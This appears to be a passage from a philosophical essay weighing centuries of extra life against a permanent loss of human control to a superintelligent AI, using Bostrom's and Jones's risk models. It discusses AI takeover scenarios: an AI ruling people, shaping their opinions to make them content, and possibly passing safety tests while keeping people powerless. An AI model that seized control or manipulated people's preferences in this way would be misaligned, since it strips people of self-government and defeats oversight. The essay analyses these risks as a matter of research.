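Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, Ines has real pots and real friends, and she makes most of her own decisions. Nozick's example would apply more directly if the AI staged elections and secretly arranged the results. Citizens would then have every experience of governing themselves without doing so. People who would object on finding out must value self-rule itself and not only the feeling of it.

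Ines's contentment might also be an adaptive preference, one that people form because they can't have the alternative. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen gives an example from a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen did not believe the widows were so much healthier. They had apparently learned to expect so little that they did not think their condition worth complaining about.

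Adapting to circumstances is not always a mistake. Elster distinguishes people who deliberately learn to want what they can have from those whose desires change without their noticing. Someone who becomes disabled may find new activities and come to value them for good reasons, and dismissing their happiness as an illusion would be insulting. If Ines knows how people used to live, has thought hard about the rules, and still doesn't want to vote on them, we should take her view seriously.

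How she came to be content therefore matters more than how content she is. If the AI shaped her opinions to make her accept the rules, she would be content whether or not she had lost anything important, so her contentment is no evidence either way. It would be better evidence if she had read the AI's fiercest critics and had lived for a while in a community that governed itself, but people born under the AI's rule might never have the chance to do either.

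The same doubt applies to the many people who say that 80 or 90 years are enough, since they have never had the chance of a longer life. They may have good reasons, or they may have accepted something they can't avoid. If we don't treat contentment under an AI as proof that self-rule is unimportant, we shouldn't treat their contentment as proof that extra centuries would be.

### Whether the master's motive matters

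Sparrow argues that an AI's motive makes no difference to whether it dominates people, since an AI that loves Ines has the same power over her as one that merely finds her useful. Bales discusses other accounts. On one, power over people is domination unless whoever holds it uses it in order to benefit them. An indifferent AI that paid people well for useful work would then dominate them, because it would be acting for its own ends. On another, power over people is not domination if they in fact benefit, so the same AI might not dominate them. Bales prefers to say that the AI does dominate them and that we should weigh this harm against the benefits. This seems better than defining domination so that higher pay could end it.

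Other wrongs may depend on the master's motive. An indifferent AI treats people purely as tools, and many would find it degrading to learn that it valued their health only as a farmer values a tractor's condition. A caring AI avoids that insult, but it may still insult people by deciding that it knows better than they do how they should live. It may also interfere more. A factory owner who cares only about output does not care what the workers eat at home, while a devoted guardian might ban their cigarettes. C. S. Lewis thought that people might be better off under robber barons than under well-meaning busybodies, because a baron's greed is sometimes satisfied. An indifferent AI would never be satisfied if more resources always advanced its goal, so Lewis's point favours only indifferent masters whose aims can be satisfied.

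It is also unclear whether an AI can wrong anyone. If it is not a moral agent, it cannot wrong Ines any more than a flood can. She would still have lost control of her future, and the developers who knowingly built the AI might have wronged her.

How secure people's benefits are depends heavily on the AI's motive. If there is a 1% chance each year that treating people stops serving an indifferent AI's goals, the chance that treatment lasts a century is about 37%. A caring AI would still have a reason to continue treatment, although its values might change or it might make a disastrous mistake.

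The motives of the powerful matter less when other people can hold them to their promises. A patient with a legal right to treatment doesn't need the hospital's director to care about patients, because a court can order the hospital to provide it. Ines has no court to go to, so her survival depends on the AI's goals.

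## How to weigh longer lives against lost control

Anyone deciding whether to build an AI like the one that rules Ines would have to weigh the centuries of life it might give people against the control they might lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk the extra years could justify, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could cure ageing, deciding never to build it would also lead to deaths.

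### Bostrom's simplest model

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400, the figure mentioned earlier for people who keep the death rate of healthy young adults. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. At a 90% risk of death, for example, people could still expect 140 years on average.

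The general version allows the quality of life to change too. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub>m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub>m<sub>0</sub>)

Here m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> are the values of a year of life before and after the launch. If life became twice as good after the launch, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

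The result depends much more on how long people would live. If superintelligence gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, with no improvement in quality of life, the threshold would be only 33%.

### Waiting for safer AI

People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, although some of them would die in the meantime. If the risk is p<sub>0</sub> today and shrinks at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest when they launch after

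t\* = (1/r) × ln[p<sub>0</sub>(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, so r is about 0.105. The best wait is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%. If research removed half of the remaining risk each year, 3.9 years would be enough. If it removed only 1%, the best choice would be to launch at once with a 50% risk, because waiting would achieve too little.

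Bostrom then adds three complications. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year cares less about distant years, and values a year of life a century from now at about 5% of a year today. Life after a successful launch might be twice as good. Extra years might also be worth less and less as life gets longer. On his middle estimate of this last effect, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth a year, the best waits are:

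| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years are worth less and less | 8.4 years |

Giving priority to people who are worse off favors a shorter wait before launching superintelligence, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and many will die before a launch that is years away. Bostrom rejects one argument for a longer wait, that living much past 70 adds little to a life. He argues that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old people now tend to be ill and lonely.

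The model assumes a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, which makes short delays look worse than they are. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die each year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, because most people alive today are far from old age. The model therefore overstates deaths in the first years of a delay about threefold, although the gap would narrow as those people aged.

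Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly run pause could move AI development into military programmes or less careful countries.

### Extra years compared with extra income

Longer life can justify much larger risks than greater wealth can. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the 2023 working-paper version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

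The society should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is now worth about 6 times a year's consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer.

How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the chance of extinction during that time would be about one in three. But if the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, already below 6, so the society should stop immediately.

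Many economists use a formula in which extra money loses its value faster. With today's consumption set at 1, one version is

u = 7 − 1/c

where u is wellbeing and c is consumption. The society should now use the AI for only 4.5 years, accepting a 4% risk of extinction for 57% more consumption. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off risk of extinction only up to one in seven.

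Longer lives avoid this limit because, Jones writes, they are "in the same units" as the risk of death. Very rich people gain little from more money, but they might gain a lot from another century of life. Jones therefore finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. This agrees with Bostrom, but both conclusions depend on people getting the extra years and on those years being good.

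### Adding survival under management

Bostrom's simple model has only two outcomes, death and success. He points out that people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, and infers that the acceptable chance of building a misaligned one could be as high as 100%. For example, if a takeover killed half of all people, as Greenblatt estimates, and the survivors lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would still be 700 years.

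That calculation counts survivors of a takeover as if the launch had succeeded. An indifferent AI might not extend their lives, and if it did, they might live under its management. The following extension of Bostrom's model adds managed survival as a third outcome, using illustrative probabilities and quality weights.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of each year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 20% | 0 |
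| People live long lives under management | 40% | 0.3 |
| People live long lives and remain free | 40% | 1 |

A value of 0.3 means that ten managed years are worth three ordinary ones. Without discounting, launching is worth

(0.4 × 0.3 × 1,400) + (0.4 × 1 × 1,400) = 168 + 560 = 728

ordinary years, compared with 40 for not launching.

Now suppose that people discount the future at a rate ρ of 3% a year. With a constant death rate m, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(m + ρ) years in today's terms. Without superintelligence this is

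1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2

and for a free life after a successful launch it is

1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6

The chances and quality weights are the same as before, so launching is worth 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 of this figure, or about 16.9. That is less than 18.2, so launching is the worse option.

Discounting causes the reversal because it reduces the value of the longer life. A successful launch makes life 35 times as long, but at a 3% discount rate that life is worth only 1.8 times as much as people's present lives. People can expect only 0.52 of that value from a launch, so the longer life would have to be worth at least 1.9 times as much as their present lives to justify the gamble.

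With a prize this small, the managed outcome also determines whether launching is worthwhile. If people were free whenever they survived, launching would be worth 0.8 × 32.6, or about 26, and would easily be the better choice. Bostrom's two-outcome model would give this answer because the only bad outcome it counts is the 20% chance of death.

The reversal is fragile. Launching is again the better choice if the discount rate is below about 2.6%, if a managed year is worth more than about 0.4, or if free life after the launch is twice as good as life now. The example shows that someone who discounts the future at an ordinary rate has to decide what a managed life is worth, as well as estimate the risk of extinction. It doesn't show that launching would be a mistake.

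For someone who doesn't discount at all, launching would still be the better choice if each managed year were worth −0.9, almost as bad as an ordinary year is good. That is hard to believe, because it means accepting a 40% chance of 14 centuries of misery.

### Three ways to count autonomy

The value of 0.3 represents lost autonomy as a reduction in the quality of each year. People do make this kind of trade. Someone who moves into a care home may give up a lot of control for better medical treatment. But if autonomy is only a quality weight, enough extra years can always make up for its loss.

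Suppose an AI keeps people in something close to a prison cell, where a year is worth only 0.05 of an ordinary one. Fourteen hundred such years are worth 70 ordinary ones, more than the 40 that people have now. If only this total matters, they should accept the cell, and they would have even more reason to accept it if they were kept there ten times longer.

A threshold avoids this by counting extra years only if people have some minimum amount of autonomy. Above that minimum, they could trade autonomy for years as before. If managed life falls below the threshold, launching in the example is worth 560 years without discounting and 13 years with it.

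An autonomy threshold is hard to defend near the boundary. Suppose an AI lets people choose their jobs, homes and partners, and this is just enough autonomy to meet the threshold. If the AI then starts assigning jobs, 1,400 years of life go from extremely valuable to worthless. The threshold also implies that a dying child whose only cure is available in a society just below it would gain nothing from another 70 years there, which is a harsh conclusion. We could make the value of life fall steeply near the boundary instead of all at once, but autonomy would then be a quality weight again, and enough extra years could outweigh its loss.

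A constraint, by contrast, limits what people may do regardless of how good the results would be. It might forbid developers to impose a permanent loss of self-government on humanity, however many years of life people would gain. Many people think about slavery this way, since doubling his slaves' lifespans would not give a slaveholder the right to own them.

Now suppose that an asteroid will kill everyone next year, and only an AI that would rule people forever can deflect it. A strict constraint forbids building the AI, so everyone dies, though still free. How a constraint should deal with risk is also unclear. If it rules out even a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss of control, it may forbid almost any powerful technology. If it allows some chance, someone has to decide how much, and the benefits will probably affect that decision.

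The weight seems most reasonable when people choose for themselves. If Ines had agreed to live under an AI in exchange for another thousand years, and could have refused without stopping anyone else from accepting, we would have little reason to overrule her. Launching a superintelligence is different because a few developers would choose for everyone, including people who would rather die free. A constraint fits that case better, except when the alternative is near-certain extinction.

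### Delays can end, but lost control may not return

People who postpone superintelligence and regret it can still build it later, but they can't undo a permanent loss of control to an AI. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits when some of the harm it does is irreversible.

Suppose that, in the example with three outcomes, ten years of research would halve both dangers, leaving a 10% chance of death, a 20% chance of management and a 70% chance of freedom. Launching after ten years is then worth 0.76 of the full prize. At a 3% discount rate, people get about 7.7 discounted years from the decade of waiting and 14.3 from what follows. The total of 22 is higher than the 16.9 from launching now or the 18.2 from never launching. Without discounting, waiting is still better than launching now, at about 837 years compared with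 728.

Waiting is valuable partly because people can still decide not to launch. Suppose the research has only a 50% chance of succeeding, and the dangers stay the same if it fails. After ten years, people launch if it has succeeded and decline if it has failed. Waiting is then worth about 20 discounted years, still more than launching now or deciding never to launch.

The 22% of the population who die during the model's ten-year delay get none of this. For someone with eight years left on average, launching now is worth 16.9 discounted years and waiting is worth about 10, so they should want to launch immediately. An average over the whole population hides their interest in launching now.

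A delay might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each generation of healthy adults might likewise find a reason to postpone the launch. He also worries that governments would need powerful means of control to enforce a worldwide ban, and that these could lead to a totalitarian state, where people would also lose control of their future. Still, human governments fall and people can repeal laws, so a ban would probably be easier to undo than the rule of a superintelligence.

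### How long a short pause should be

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best time to pause is late in development, when researchers can test the finished system. In one scenario, developers need another five years to build it, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system is built, that rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, drops to 25% a year for the next year, and then falls again. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

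Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, if people could also choose how quickly to build the system, they would often do better to speed up. With a 20% risk in the same scenario, the best plan is to get the finished system immediately, test it for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. This result depends heavily on assuming that safety research goes fastest once the dangerous system exists, and that the system stays contained while researchers study it.

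Developers could also pause earlier and more often. For example, a rule could require AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Bostrom's pause comes once, between building a superintelligence and deploying it widely. The other kind of pause would come each time a much stronger model was ready to work on its successor, so people could catch problems before building a superintelligence. Several of these pauses could add up to a year or more.

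At current death rates, between 10 and 15 million people die in 60 to 90 days. Even if an immediate launch would have saved all of them, a 90-day wait would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.2 percentage points. At Bostrom's fastest rate of safety research, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lower a 20% risk to about 15% or 16%. He chose that rate as an illustration, but even a much slower one would justify the wait.

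A pause achieves much less if developers will launch no matter what they find. Bostrom adds safety tests to one of his models and finds that the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Governments could make companies act on bad results if they had the power to block a launch. But most safety tests are designed to detect signs that an AI would do harm, and an AI that would keep people comfortable but powerless might pass many of them.

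### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

Bostrom's risk figure can also mean the expected share of people who die. One reader of the paper used this to make an uncomfortable comparison between two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both give people an average of 42 years, so under the simple model they are equally good, and slightly better than the 40 years people have now.

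Almost everyone would find the second deal horrifying. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first deal is worse, because the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild. The reader concluded that if we reject the second deal, we should also reject the first.

Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include other considerations. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. The second deal would also leave people with extremely unequal lives.

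The difference between killing people and letting technology develop is real, but it shrinks when developers know the risk and launch anyway. The objection also applies to the later models at lower levels of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, then under the life-expectancy model the best time to launch is when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

### Future generations

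In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future people, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. Häggström thinks Bostrom can always say he was only exploring one moral view, while readers in power treat the results as advice.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He also accepted that people would probably quote the paper as loosely as his critics feared.

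Even a modest concern for future people greatly changes the results. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people maximise their own life expectancy by launching after 9.4 years at a 19% risk. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy, they could wait nearly 20 years, launch at a 6% risk, and still expect to live for more than 800 years.

Existing people also have their own reasons to care about extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that parents can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but extinction takes that away. Bostrom argues that old people who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who want an earlier one for their grandparents. His argument covers only living relatives, so it doesn't address the wish to have descendants.

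### Longer lives without superintelligence

The extra years count in favour of superintelligence only if people can't get them another way. DaystarEld, a pseudonymous commenter on the paper, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely people are to get them another way. Bostrom models safety research in several phases and under eight scenarios, but examines a medical breakthrough only as a "what if".

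A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, gives people alive today 1,400 years. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 1,400 = 720

and the highest risk worth taking in the simple model drops from 97% to 49%. With a 10% chance of a breakthrough, it would be 87%.

Bostrom accepts the principle and thinks that if people became confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when AI would be much safer. He also agreed in the discussion that better longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the optimal wait before launch, but noted that progress so far has been slow. But with a 3% discount rate, even a very large fall in deaths before launch lengthens his recommended pauses only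 moderately, because people are still impatient for a better life.

DaystarEld's objection is strong against the claim that everyone will die if nobody builds superintelligence. It is weaker for people in their eighties, who would need a breakthrough soon. But medicine that people control would extend lives without putting a superintelligence in charge, so funding it reduces the pressure to risk both survival and freedom.

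### Consent and what people would choose

Häggström also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people without asking what they want. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he considers too strict.

Answering a similar criticism, Bostrom said that in his surgery comparison the patient still makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can help the patient choose. But a patient decides only about their own body, whereas here a majority would decide for a minority that might refuse and for children too young to be asked. People would also have to consent to the managed outcome, because those who accepted a risk of death might not have accepted a permanent ruler, and they could not withdraw their consent later.

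Häggström expects that most people offered a life of a thousand years would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030, but he cites no survey that tests this. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, quoted in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people asked in the simplest way did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. One commenter took this as evidence that most people care mainly about those already alive. Others pointed to rules for storing nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, which suggest at least some concern for later generations.

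We have better evidence about how people trade years of life for health. Bostrom cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health, which means they valued a year in their present condition at no less than 0.92 of a healthy one. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to keep that time.

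If people under an AI's management felt the same way, a value of 0.3 for their years would be much too low. Outsiders might be making the same mistake about Ines that the patients' relatives made. But the patients had known both good and bad health, and nobody had shaped their opinions to make them accept a hospital bed. Researchers could ask people today how many years of managed life they would give up to live the rest in freedom. The answers would show what people want before a launch, while they can still refuse, though none of them would have lived under a superintelligence.
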